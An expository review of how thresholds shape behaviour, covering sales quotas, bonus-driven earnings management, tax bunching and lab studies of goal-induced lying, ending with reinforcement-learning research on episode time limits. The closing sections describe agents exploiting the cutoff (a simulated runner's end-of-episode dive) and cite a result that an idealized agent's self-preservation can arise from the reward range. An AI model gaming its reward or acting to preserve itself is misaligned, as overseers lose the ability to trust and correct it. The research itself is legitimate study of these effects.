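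Salespeople who had reached their quarterly quota a month early sold $38,700 more than their baseline in the quarter's last month, although Steenburgh's own example suggests that someone who has already earned the quarterly bonus should relax. They may have kept going because those sales still counted toward the full-year quota. But sorting people by their past sales also partly sorts them by luck, such as strong demand in their territory that year, so not all of the extra revenue has to come from extra effort.

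### Profits below, inside and above the bonus range

Executives can move profit between years without changing when sales happen. Reported profit differs from cash from operations because accountants record many items at a different time from the payment. For example, a sale in December adds to that year's profit even if the customer pays in February. These differences are called *accruals*. Accounting rules fix some of them, but executives can influence others, for example by choosing how quickly to write off a machine. Profit added this way usually comes out of a later year's profit.

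In *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, Healy (1984) looked for these choices at 94 of the largest US industrial companies, using data from 1930 to 1980. Their bonus plans typically paid nothing until profit reached a lower limit, then put a fixed percentage of profit above that limit into a bonus pool. In 1980, for example, Standard Oil of California set aside 2% of income above 6% of its capital. Thirty of the companies also had an upper limit. Both limits were kinks, since pay didn't jump at either one.

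Suppose the lower limit is a profit of 100, the cap is 130, and a manager can move 10 of profit between this year and next.

- With a profit of 97 this year and 120 expected next year, she could pull 10 forward and report 107 and 110, for a bonus on 17 in total. If she pushes 10 back instead, she reports 87 and 130, for a bonus on 30. Accountants call this "taking a bath".
- With 115 this year and 115 next year, the total bonus is the same either way, but pulling profit forward brings the bonus sooner and makes it more certain.
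- With 140 this year and 115 next year, anything above 130 earns no bonus this year. Pushing 10 back raises the total on which she earns a bonus from 45 to 55.

Healy predicted low accruals when profit was below the lower limit or above the cap, and higher accruals in between. The results mostly matched this prediction. For example, changes in inventory added to profit in 80% of company-years inside the range, compared with 59% below it and 69% above it. But companies without a cap had negative accruals about equally often below the lower limit (62%) and above it (64%), although the average accrual was lower when profit was below the limit.

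Healy acknowledged that his comparison was flawed because he put a company in the lowest group if its reported profit, which includes accruals, was below the lower limit. Suppose a company has a cash flow of 105 and a lower limit of 100. An ordinary accounting adjustment of −10 reduces its profit to 95, so it enters the lowest group with a negative accrual even if no manager manipulated the figures. Some of the difference between the groups therefore came from how he sorted the companies. Inventories cause a related problem. An unexpected rise in demand reduces them, which lowers accruals and raises cash, the same pattern that would appear if a manager were hiding profit above the cap.

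A further test dealt with part of this by comparing companies with similar cash flows but different plans. In nine of ten comparisons, companies with profit above a cap had lower accruals than companies without a cap, while companies with profit below their cap had higher accruals, also in nine of ten. This reversal would be expected if managers were moving profit between years, since profit held back in one year has to appear in another.

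Ma and Olson (2026), in *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, note that one later team could replicate only some of Healy's findings and another found the opposite. Ma and Olson use a narrower measure, based on tax. In the third quarter, a US company must use its best estimate of its tax rate for the whole year, and tax is one of the last accounts it closes before announcing results. If the company has a pre-tax profit of $100 million and an estimated tax rate of 25%, its expected after-tax profit is $75 million. If the final rate is 23.5%, after-tax profit becomes $76.5 million, which would clear a bonus threshold of $76 million.

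Ma and Olson found that companies tended to lower their tax rate in the fourth quarter when this could help a chief executive's bonus. Almost all of these reductions occurred under plans that paid a lump sum at the threshold, mainly where profit would otherwise have fallen short. The adjustments dropped sharply once profit was past the threshold. This pattern fits the theory, which predicts more adjustment at a notch than at a kink because a small adjustment gains far more at a notch. They found no sign that executives saved profit for later once they had passed the cap.

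Like Healy, they found that companies below the threshold tended to push profit down. However, their main test for this group sorts companies by actual profit, so an unexpected tax bill could put a company below the threshold without any planning. The result held when they classified companies in other ways. Their sample is small and covers only companies that base bonuses on after-tax profit under standard accounting rules.

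Fourth-quarter results can be unusual for reasons other than people chasing bonuses. Binz and Kapons found that sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year but profits were lower, averaging −15.4% of assets compared with about −10.5% in the other quarters. The averages are negative because the sample includes many loss-making firms. Most of the difference came from estimated costs, such as bad debts and warranty claims. The difference was larger at firms that employed fewer people to track costs, which suggests that many firms underestimate their costs during the year and correct this at the end.

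### The missing small losses

Zero profit is another threshold, though pay plans don't usually set it. A company that reports a small profit instead of a small loss may get better terms from lenders, suppliers and employees. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) counted how many companies reported each level of profit. They found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases in profit from one year to the next, and unusually many small increases.

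To compare companies of different sizes, researchers divided each company's profit by its market value, the total value of its shares. They sorted the results into narrow bins and compared the number of companies in each bin with the average of the two bins beside it. Suppose 100 companies fall in the second bin below zero, 60 in the first bin below zero and 180 in the first bin above. The expected number in the middle bin is 140, so it is 80 companies short. This shortfall suggests that some companies with small losses found a way to report small profits.

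Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that dividing earnings by share price could itself produce such a gap. Investors usually pay less for shares of a company that loses money. Suppose one company earns 10 cents a share and its shares cost $10, while another loses 10 cents a share and its shares cost $4. Dividing by the price gives a profit of 1% and a loss of 2.5%, so the loss ends up further from zero. If this happens often, it will empty the bins just below zero even if every company reports honestly.

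The selection of companies can have a similar effect. Databases of analysts' forecasts cover only the companies that analysts follow, and they may leave out more companies with small losses than with small profits. When Durtschi and Easton looked at profit per share without dividing by the price, the gap at zero disappeared. They concluded that the shape of the distribution alone is not evidence that anyone managed earnings.

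Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the critics had hidden a real gap. In a test of total profit in dollars, Durtschi and Easton had used bins $100,000 wide for every company, which blurs the gap for both small and large companies. Among companies worth $7.5 million, the median in the smallest quarter of the sample, $100,000 is a large sum, so most of those in the bin just below zero would be too far away to reach a profit. Managers of a company worth $2 billion, about the median in the largest quarter, could make up losses many bins below zero. The smallest companies also supplied most of the observations near zero, so they dominated the combined results.

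Burgstahler and Chuk repeated the test without dividing profit by anything, using bins that grew with company size, from $20,000 to $2.5 million. The gap was now clear in the three larger size groups. The test was inconclusive for the smallest companies, whose profits were most often just above zero. A pile-up there could be natural, because the average of the neighboring bins always underestimates a peak.

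One possible worry is that Burgstahler and Dichev picked the bin widths that gave the result they wanted. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* (2023) avoids this problem with a statistical test that needs no bins, and it also supports their result. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* (2014) addresses selection by comparing matched pairs, and studies irregularities in reported profit per share, such as in the last digit. Burgstahler and Chuk found a related pattern, with fewer companies than expected just below round figures such as 20 or 30 cents a share and more than expected just above. Price differences between profitable and unprofitable companies can't explain a gap at 30 cents, because the companies on both sides are profitable.

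They also cite Gilliam and colleagues' finding that the gap at zero disappeared after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US rules on financial reporting. The problems Durtschi and Easton described didn't disappear then. The replies make it likely that the original gap was real, though it may not exist in more recent accounts.

Even a real gap doesn't show what the companies did, because the count of companies on each side of zero would be the same whether they worked harder, cut spending or changed an accounting estimate. Burgstahler and Dichev found signs that companies increased profit through both cash flow from operations and changes in working capital, such as inventories and unpaid bills. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found abnormal business activity among companies with small profits, which suggests that some changed their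 operations as well as their accounts.

### What a pile-up can measure

Tax economists face a similar problem when taxpayers cluster at a kink, an income where the tax rate changes, and they have gone furthest in using the size of the cluster to measure behavior. Where the rate rises, people keep less of each extra dollar they earn above the kink, so some who would have earned slightly more stop there instead. A cap on commission creates the same incentive.

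The usual measure is the *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in income when the share of an extra dollar that a person keeps changes by 1%. For a small change in the tax rate, the formula is

$$e \approx \frac{B/h_0}{z^*\,\Delta t/(1-t)}$$

where B is the number of extra people at the kink and h₀ is the number of people per dollar of income who would be near it if the tax rate didn't change. The income at the kink is z*, the tax rate below it is t, and the rise in the rate is Δt. Dividing B by h₀ gives the width of the income range that the extra people came from.

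Suppose the tax rate rises from 30% to 40% at an income of $50,000. A taxpayer keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar below that income and 60 cents above it, which is about 14% less. Suppose also that 300 extra people report exactly $50,000, and that if the rate had stayed at 30% there would be one person for every $5 of income. The 300 people must then have come from the $1,500 just above $50,000, so the largest cut in income was 3%. The elasticity is 3% divided by 14%, or about 0.2.

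Nobody can observe how many people would have been in that range without the tax change, because people have changed their incomes in response to it. If there would have been one person for every $10 of income, the same 300 people came from a range of $3,000, and the elasticity is about 0.4. With one person for every $2.50, it is about 0.1. Researchers usually estimate this number by drawing a smooth curve through the counts of people at incomes further from the kink, but people above the kink have also responded to the higher rate.

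Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that if the missing distribution can have any shape, the amount of bunching at a kink contains no information about the size of the elasticity. A researcher who limits the possible shapes can get a range of estimates, and one who specifies the shape completely can get a single estimate. The alternative is to observe similar people under different tax schedules. For sales quotas, that would mean studying what happens when a firm changes its pay plan.

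People can also stay at the kink without changing how much they work. In Denmark, for example, self-employed people can hold their taxable income there by leaving profit in the business and withdrawing it in a later year. Le Maire and Schjerning (2013), in *Tax bunching, income shifting and self-employment*, extended the bunching formula to allow for this and found that more than half of the bunching among these taxpayers came from moving income between years. After they removed that part, the elasticity was between 0.14 and 0.20. Treating all the bunching as a change in work would therefore greatly overestimate how much taxes affect work.

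Sales can also bunch at a kink where the commission rate goes up, as they did at the upper thresholds in the Chinese clothing shops. A person who cares only about pay and effort has no reason to stop at such a kink, since the next sale earns more than the last, so the number of people around it should fall. Kuhn and Yu suggest that the teams treated these thresholds as goals worth reaching for their own sake. The usual formula leaves out such motives, so it can't convert this bunching into an elasticity.

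### Which response each study isolates

| Study | What the researchers compared | Response it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Oyer | Sales across fiscal quarters | Neither effort nor timing alone |
| Larkin | Deal prices when the salesperson did and did not gain from closing | Timing of real sales |
| Steenburgh | Each person's revenue before and after a bonus deadline | Mainly effort, if resellers' sales capture customers' buying cycles |
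| Healy | Accruals below, inside and above the bonus range | Mostly the timing of reported profit, with some real changes in inventory |
| Ma and Olson | Tax rates in the third and fourth quarters | Reported profit |
| Burgstahler and Dichev | Numbers of small profits and small losses | None of the three alone |
| Le Maire and Schjerning | Taxable income at a kink, allowing for income moved between years | Timing of taxable income, separately from other responses |

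Larkin's study and Ma and Olson's give the clearest evidence of gaming because each measures something that harder work wouldn't change in the same way. Larkin's measures price cuts, which a salesperson doesn't need to make to work harder, and Ma and Olson's measures the company's tax rate, which an executive can't lower by selling more. Neither study shows how much the same people would have produced without the threshold, so neither can show whether the plan was worth its cost.

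## Changes of pay plan and experiments with people

When a firm changes its pay plan, researchers can observe the same people under two sets of rules. They still have to separate the plan's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. This is easier if some staff stay on the old plan, but firms often switch everyone at once.

### From a bonus to a commission

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013), in *Bonuses versus Commissions*, studied 458 sales territories of a drug company in an emerging economy over 36 months. The company introduced a new pay plan halfway through. Its salespeople visited pharmacies to get its drugs stocked and doctors to get them prescribed.

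Until September 2008, salespeople received a salary plus a lump sum if their territory reached its quarterly quota. The lump sum was about 2.5% of the quota. The researchers persuaded the company to replace the lump sum with a commission. Its managers chose to pay 8.33% of sales above a new quota, which they set at 70% of the old one. The next table shows what each plan paid, on top of salary, in a territory with an old quota of 100.

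| Sales in the quarter | Bonus plan | Commission plan |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 99 | 0 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 120 | 2.50 | 4.17 |

The new plan replaced a notch with a kink, but it also lowered the threshold. The first 70 units still earned nothing, so the plan wasn't linear. Under the bonus plan, 14% of salespeople met their quarterly quota, compared with 60% under the commission plan.

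Kishore and colleagues use a simple model to predict who would respond. A salesperson's sales equal her ability times her effort, and the cost of effort rises with its square. In one of their numerical examples, the bonus plan pays 5 for selling 50 units, and the commission plan pays 0.12 for each unit above 8.33, so both pay 5 at 50 units. The model then gives these sales for three levels of ability:

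| Ability | Sales under the bonus | Sales under the commission |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | 20 |
| 1.8 | 50 | 39 |
| 3.0 | 50 | 108 |

The weakest salesperson would need to put in effort worth 7.4 to earn a bonus of 5, so she doesn't try. The commission gives her a reason to make some effort. The strongest stops at 50 units under the bonus plan but sells more under the commission. The middle one sells less under the commission, because she no longer has to reach 50 to earn anything. If the commission rate is 0.40 and the commission quota is raised so that the plans still pay the same at 50 units, nobody sells less.

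Kishore and colleagues estimate that the actual switch raised revenue per salesperson by about 24%, but their coefficient of 0.239 on the logarithm of revenue is equivalent to a rise of 27%. As the model predicts, the least productive territories gained most. The coefficient was 0.415 at the 10th percentile of productivity and 0.200 at the 90th.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the study had no control group. The researchers and the company avoided one because they worried that people would behave differently if they knew colleagues were on another plan. Unadjusted average quarterly revenue per salesperson rose by only 10%, in a country where the drug market had been growing at double-digit rates.

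The larger estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for the month, the territory, the size of the sales team and the quota. But all the territories switched in the same month, so adjusting for the month can't fully separate the new plan from other changes at that time. The quota adjustment is also questionable because it assumes that a lower quota reflects less potential in a territory, when the new plan itself had cut quotas by 30%. Without this adjustment, the coefficient rose to 0.558. In quarterly data, Kishore and colleagues found coefficients of 0.210 for territories with one salesperson and 0.156 for those with several. All these estimates are positive, but they differ in size.

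### Sales that reverse in the next month

The evidence on timing depends less on a control group because it comes from comparing months within each plan. Kishore and colleagues, like Steenburgh, looked for changes in the last month of a quarter that reversed the next month, a sign that orders had moved between the two.

They grouped territories by how much of the quota each had reached two months into the quarter. The next table gives their coefficients as percentage differences from ordinary months.

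| Share of quota reached after two months | Bonus: last month | Bonus: month after | Commission: last month | Commission: month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | −34% | +36% | +32% | +5% |
| Two-thirds to all | +16% | +3% | +10% | 0% |
| One-third to two-thirds | +5% | −11% | +5% | 0% |
| Less than one-third | −27% | +18% | −17% | +8% |

Under the bonus plan, territories that had already reached their quota sold much less in the last month (a coefficient of −0.417) and much more in the next (+0.308), as if they had delayed orders. Territories that were far behind did the same. Those between one-third and two-thirds of the way to their quota sold slightly more in the last month and then less, which suggests they brought orders forward.

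Kishore and colleagues conclude that people past the quota also worked less, because the later rise (0.308) was smaller than the drop (0.417). In percentage terms, however, the two are roughly equal, so delayed orders could account for nearly all of the drop. The evidence for lower effort is stronger in territories that were far behind, where the later rise made up only about two-thirds of the drop.

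Under the commission plan, territories past the quota sold more in the last month instead of less, since each extra sale now earned money. None of the changes in the month after was clearly different from zero. Comparing the two plans also helps to rule out another explanation for the pattern under the bonus plan, that pharmacies had bought so much early in the quarter that their shelves were full. Full shelves should have reduced sales under both plans.

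The test has weaknesses. Territories past the quota and territories far behind it each made up only about 2% of the monthly records. The timing regressions also don't adjust for the calendar month, although demand for the drugs was seasonal. Still, this company is a likely place to find shifting, because pharmacy orders were small and frequent and salespeople could influence their timing by offering longer credit. Steenburgh's office-equipment sellers, who showed little sign of shifting, had to negotiate large contracts instead.

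### Why visits to doctors fell

The commission plan also drew salespeople away from doctors, whom the company considered important for its long-term sales. Their average daily visits to doctors fell from 10.1 under the bonus plan to 7.9 under the commission, while their visits to pharmacies rose from 4.9 to 6.7. A visit to a doctor rarely produced an immediate order, and even if the doctor prescribed the company's brand, a pharmacist could legally substitute an equivalent drug. The company couldn't trace sales to particular doctors, so it only enforced a minimum of about 7.5 visits a day.

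The averages hide a large change at the quota. These are the daily visits by salespeople who reached it:

| Visits per day | Bonus: before quota | Bonus: after quota | Commission: before quota | Commission: after quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 8.0 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Pharmacies | 6.3 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

Before reaching the quota, people on both plans made few doctor visits beyond the required number. After reaching it, those on the bonus plan had nothing to gain from another pharmacy order that quarter, so they spent their time visiting doctors. Those on the commission plan still earned 8.33% on every further sale, so time spent with doctors meant less commission.

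The commission therefore caused both the gain in sales and the neglect of doctors. It paid for extra sales in situations where the bonus plan had paid nothing, so salespeople moved their time toward whatever produced sales. Under the bonus plan, they had some time that they could not have used to earn more, and the company benefited from some of it.

Whether the company gained from the new plan depends on how much those doctor visits were worth. Average incentive pay per salesperson more than doubled, but revenue per territory net of that pay still rose by about 20%, before adjusting for market growth. If doctors gradually stopped recommending the company's drugs, some of the loss might appear only after the 18 months of data on the new plan.

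### A plan without a quota or ceiling

Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair, two marketing researchers, predicted the effects of a new pay plan before a large US contact lens manufacturer adopted it. The company's old plan had both a quota and a ceiling.

Kishore and colleagues cite Misra and Nair's finding that higher sales led to higher quotas later, which economists call *ratcheting*. A salesperson who has a very good quarter must then sell more in the next one to earn the same pay, so she may hold back even when she is far below the ceiling. Kishore and colleagues found no sign of ratcheting at the drug company.

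Misra and Nair had three years of records for 87 salespeople. They built a model in which each person plans ahead, weighing the burden of effort today against its effect on current pay and future quotas. They estimated how burdensome each person found effort from how that person's sales changed with the distance to quota and the time left. They could then use the model to predict how much the same people would sell under a different pay plan.

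The simulations predicted higher profits without quotas. Misra and Nair also recommended removing the ceiling and calculating incentive pay over shorter periods. The company introduced a plan without a quota at the start of 2009, after making some modifications to their proposal, according to the business school Chicago Booth. Rigoglioso (2011) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month, and that the plan was very popular with the sales staff.

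This result supports the idea that the old plan was holding sales back, because a prediction made in advance is harder to fit to the facts than a later explanation. But the 9% is a comparison over time, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed. The 2009 recession probably lowered sales, in which case the new plan did more than the figure suggests. The result also doesn't separate the effect of dropping the quota from the effects of the other changes. Kishore and colleagues warn that removing ceilings could do harm where salespeople have important work that earns them nothing, as at the drug company.

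### Daily quotas instead of monthly ones

A firm can also keep its quotas but shorten the period they cover. Suppose a shop assistant must make 100 sales in 25 working days and has made only 20 after 12 days. She now needs more than six sales a day instead of four, so she may give up for the rest of the month. With a daily quota of four, an earlier shortfall would not make later quotas harder to meet, because she would start from zero each morning.

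*The Effects of Quota Frequency* (Chung, Narayandas and Chang, 2021) reports a test of this idea at a Swedish retail chain with about 350 salespeople in more than 80 stores. In May 2015 the chain switched all but five of its stores from monthly to daily quotas, keeping those five as a control group. Under daily quotas, productivity rose by 11.7% in the bottom quarter of salespeople, while sales fell by 8.1% in the top quarter.

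The best salespeople had turned to cheaper products, which reduced the firm's profit. A likely reason is that an expensive product takes longer to sell, and the customer may leave without buying it. A good salesperson can make up for a few such failures over a month, but under a daily quota one failure may make her miss the target, so several small sales are safer.

An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance*, also reports that customers returned fewer goods under daily quotas, which helped the firm. It found that strong salespeople gave up more often early in the month than they had under the monthly plan. A slow morning can put a daily quota out of reach, whereas the afternoon's sales would still count toward a monthly one. Shorter quota periods therefore give people more chances to give up, although they limit how long each lapse lasts.

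The control group makes this a better test than a before-and-after comparison, although five stores are few and people may respond differently once a daily quota is no longer new. Chung, Kim and Park (2025), in *Time dependence and time preference*, also studied a Swedish retailer's switch from monthly to daily quotas, probably at the same company, so the results are not independent confirmation. Texas McCombs' *For Sales Quota Periods, One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a university summary of that research, reports that weak salespeople again improved, strong ones did slightly worse, and sales became less variable.

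Doug Chung, who worked on both studies, attributes the difference to how much people value future rewards. Someone who cares little about a bonus several weeks away needs more frequent "pacers" to keep working. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* similarly finds that quarterly bonuses help weak performers stay on track for their annual quotas. For these people, replacing one distant threshold with several nearer ones can help, even though each creates an incentive to relax or give up.

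### Thresholds as goals

Money may not be the only reason people respond to thresholds. Kuhn and Yu measured the pile-ups at the Chinese clothing shops, including those at the two upper thresholds, which paid no lump sum. They looked at the last day of each month, a team's final chance to reach a threshold, and selected the days when the team was less than three days' worth of sales away. They then compared sales on those days with the same shop's sales on other days.

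Kuhn and Yu divided daily sales into ranges $100 wide. On the last day, a team's chance of landing in the range that just reached the first upper threshold was 11.4 percentage points higher than the usual 7.7% or so. For the second upper threshold, the chance was 14.9 points higher than the usual 5.9%. They also ran a simpler version of the test at twelve made-up thresholds that had no effect on pay, and found no significant pile-up at any of them.

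Teams' total sales were also higher on these days, by an average of $240 (41%) when the main target was within reach and $191 (33%) when the first upper threshold was. For the second upper threshold, the estimated increase was $258, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. At the main target, nearly all the extra cases at or just above the threshold replaced days with lower sales. If teams had been holding back sales to land on the target, they would have replaced days with higher sales.

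The pile-up was absent in teams of two and largest in teams of four or more, which supports Kuhn and Yu's view that the thresholds served as shared goals. If members had been pursuing the thresholds separately, the pile-up should have been smaller in larger teams, because pay depended on the whole team's sales and the temptation to leave the hard work to others grows with team size. Team leaders often promoted a threshold as a common goal when it was close, and the monthly pay slip labeled the ranges above the main target "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb".

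The pile-up was largest when a team needed between one and two days' worth of normal sales to reach the threshold, and smaller when the threshold was easier or harder to reach. Other research on goals has found the same preference for moderate difficulty. Kuhn and Yu also found that reaching a threshold did not affect promotions or job security.

These results suggest that a firm could lose something by moving to a completely linear plan, since its teams would have no thresholds to aim for, but they don't show how much. Every shop had the same type of plan, so Kuhn and Yu couldn't compare monthly sales with and without thresholds. A team that works very hard on the last day may also have worked less hard earlier in the month. And a firm might be able to announce a goal without attaching pay to it.

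### False reports just short of a goal

Company records rarely reveal how much people exaggerate their results, because nobody else knows the true ones. In a laboratory, researchers can let participants score their own work and later compare their claims with what they actually did. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) did this in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, where participants made words from sets of letters. Those who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than those told only to do their best. Overstatement was especially common among participants who had fallen just short of the goal.

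This happened whether or not reaching the goal earned them money. A goal alone can therefore encourage false reports, just as the thresholds in the clothing shops seem to have encouraged real sales without a lump sum. But a shop team had to find customers, while a participant could reach the goal by writing down a higher number.

The comparison with people who were doing their best doesn't show whether targets cause more cheating than other kinds of performance pay. Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010), in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, tested this with a similar word game under three pay plans. One paid a bonus for reaching a target, another paid the same amount for every word, and the third, a tournament, rewarded people for doing better than others. Actual productivity was about the same under all three. People made more false claims under the target plan than under either of the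 others, and more people made at least one.

The linear plan also rewarded lying, but each invented word earned only the pay for one word. Under the target plan, one invented word could earn the entire bonus for someone who was one word short. People who are uncomfortable with lying may tell one small lie for a large gain but refuse to tell many lies for small gains. Someone without that discomfort would claim as many words as possible under the linear plan, so the plan's advantage depends on how participants feel about lying and whether they expect anyone to check.

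## Experiments with time limits in simulated tasks

Researchers who study pay plans can rarely change one feature and hold everything else fixed. In a simulation, experimenters can change only how training handles the time limit, retrain the agents and compare the results. Pardo and colleagues did this in 2018, using small tasks and standard algorithms of the time.

### A reward whose cost comes later

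Their simplest task, Last Moment, has two states. The agent starts in the first, where it can stay for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. Once in the second state, the agent can't leave and loses 1 at every further step. The episode stops after a fixed number of steps.

If k steps remain, including the jump itself, jumping now earns 1 − (k − 1) in total.

| Steps left | Total reward from jumping now |
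|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 |
| 10 | −8 |

A time-aware agent should therefore stay where it is until the last step and then jump. This works only because the episode ends before the penalties start. A salesperson who offers a discount on March 31 to bring forward an April order faces a similar choice, but she will still be working in April, when that order will be missing from her sales.

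If the task had no end, the agent would gain 1 by jumping and then lose 1 at every later step. With discount factor γ, the jump would be worth

$$1 - (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This is negative whenever γ is above ½. At γ = 0.99 it is −98, so the agent should never jump. With the same rewards, jumping can be the best action or a very bad one, depending on whether the time limit is part of the task.

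An agent that can't observe the time has to follow the same rule at every step, so it can't wait until the last step to jump. It could jump at random, but in episodes of three steps or more it would jump too early so often that it does better by staying where it is.

### Taking more risk as time runs out

In another task, Queue of Cars, the agent drives in a slow line of traffic and has to reach an exit nine places ahead. At each step it can stay in line, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision. A collision ends the episode. The agent earns 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

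The next table shows the agent's chance of success when the exit is one place ahead, calculated from these probabilities. The calculation assumes that the agent makes the best choice at every later step.

| Steps left | Stay in line now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |

With one step left, the agent should overtake, since a collision is no worse than running out of time. With two or three steps left, it should stay in line, because it will get another try. Time-aware agents learned to do this, overtaking more when little time remained relative to the distance left. Agents without a clock learned a fixed mix of the two actions for each place in the line, and the mix differed between training runs. The time limit is part of this task, so taking more risk near the end is right, as it was for the losing soccer team.

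The diving runner in Hopper, a standard test, is a different case because its reward doesn't depend on reaching a target. The runner gets more reward the further it travels, plus a bonus for every step it stays up. Its final dive would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued.

Linear pay would not prevent the runner from doing this. It discourages a salesperson from moving orders between months because an order earns the same in April as in March. But the runner's losses all come after rewards stop being counted, so they don't reduce its return. Removing a threshold therefore addresses only one of the two causes of end-of-period behavior.

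### Bootstrapping at the cutoff

A designer who wants a runner that keeps going could remove the time limit, but short episodes give the agent more varied experience. Pardo and colleagues kept the short episodes and used bootstrapping at the cutoff, which gives the learning target y:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a natural ending} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a cutoff} \end{cases}$$

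Here r is the reward just received and v̂(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

In Last Moment, being in the trap forever is worth −1/(1 − γ), or −100 at γ = 0.99. If an agent that has learned this value jumps on the last step, the learning target for the jump is 1 without bootstrapping and 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98 with it. The second target is the jump's value in the endless task, so the agent no longer gains anything by waiting for the cutoff.

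The change had a large effect on Hopper. An agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In the main comparison, agents trained on 300-step episodes and were tested for up to a million steps. Agents with bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard agents, both on Hopper and on a two-legged walking task.

A third test had no natural ending. The agent controlled a ball that pushed a cube to one target after another, earning a reward of 1 for each. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for a single target. In tests of 1,000 steps, agents with bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard agents.

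The method depends on good value estimates. If an agent entered the trap only on the last step of each episode, it would never experience a penalty, and nothing would push its estimate of the trap's value below zero. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from a wide range of states, so that the agent also learns about situations it would otherwise reach only near the end.

Another solution is to let each run continue past its nominal limit until later rewards hardly matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how long this takes. If rewards never exceed 1 in size, ignoring everything after n extra steps changes the return by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, keeping this error below 1 takes 459 extra steps. In Last Moment, an agent that jumped at the nominal limit would then receive a return of about −97, close to the correct −98. This method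 needs no estimate of the last state's value, but the simulation has to run for longer.

### What goes wrong without a clock

Hiding the clock stops an agent from timing an exploit such as the dive, but it causes a different problem if training still treats the cutoff as a natural ending. The same state sometimes leads to further rewards and sometimes to a sudden end, and the agent has no information to distinguish the two cases. It therefore learns an average of the two, which may be wrong in both cases.

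Pardo and colleagues show how this misleads an agent on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying still gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. A time-aware agent goes to the nearest goal if it has time and otherwise stays still. An agent that can't observe the time always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there before the episode ends.

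A move into the larger goal is worth 49. From cells further away, the update adds the next cell's value about two-thirds of the time and adds nothing the rest of the time, because the episode has just ended. The formula then gives a value of about 31 for a cell two moves from the goal, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. But an episode lasts only three steps, so an agent four moves away can't reach the goal. If the agent can't reach either goal in time, the correct value is 0, which it gets by staying still.

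Some learning methods use the whole episode's return instead of estimates of later states. They avoid this error, but an agent trained with them still can't time the jump in Last Moment without a clock.

The researchers also compared agents with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks. The clock improved performance and stability on several of them. Agents without it often did equally well at first and then stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, more of their episodes ended at the time limit instead of in a fall, so they received more conflicting updates. Their training often went badly wrong without discounting. In Hopper, one such agent stayed in place and collected at least the bonus for not falling.

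The same confusion may explain why Zhang and Sutton found in 2017 that a large store of past steps could severely harm learning. Many agents keep such a store and learn from it repeatedly. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the finding on one of the original tasks, which had a 200-step limit. When they added bootstrapping at the cutoff, learning became much faster and the size of the store had almost no effect.

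*rl-triton* (2026), a library for running these calculations on graphics processors, treats natural endings and cutoffs differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "most consequential implementation detail" in reinforcement learning.

### Agents that can end the episode

When an agent can influence when an episode ends, the sign of the reward strongly affects whether it benefits from ending early. Suppose an agent can leave after one more step or continue for 10. Leaving early raises its total reward by 9 if each step gives −1, but lowers it by 9 if each step gives +1.

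*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two that are identical except for the sign of the reward. They test programs that learn a reward function by watching someone perform a task. Many such programs wrongly assign terminal states a value of zero. If the rewards they learn for all other states are negative, the agent ends episodes early, whatever the demonstrator was trying to do. If those rewards are positive, it prolongs them as long as possible. Either bias can be mistaken for skill on a task where it happens to be correct, so a program has to pass both tests.

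A designer can also reverse the incentive by accident. If a walking robot receives only an effort penalty of 0.3 at every step, and falling ends the episode, it gets a higher total reward by falling early. Adding 1 to the reward at every step makes each step worth 0.7, so the robot does better by staying up. In an episode of fixed length, the same addition would not change the best policy.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) describe this effect exactly in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their method treats each violation of a limit, such as too much force on a joint, as lowering the chance that the agent "survives" to earn later rewards. They prove that adding a constant to the reward is equivalent to rewarding the agent for a higher probability of survival. They used this result when training a simulated human body with 90 muscles,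 setting the reward to 1 minus the effort.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a more general result about an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death, after which its rewards would all be zero. If rewards are never positive, it takes such an action whenever one is available. This suggests that a drive for self-preservation can come from the range of the rewards alone.

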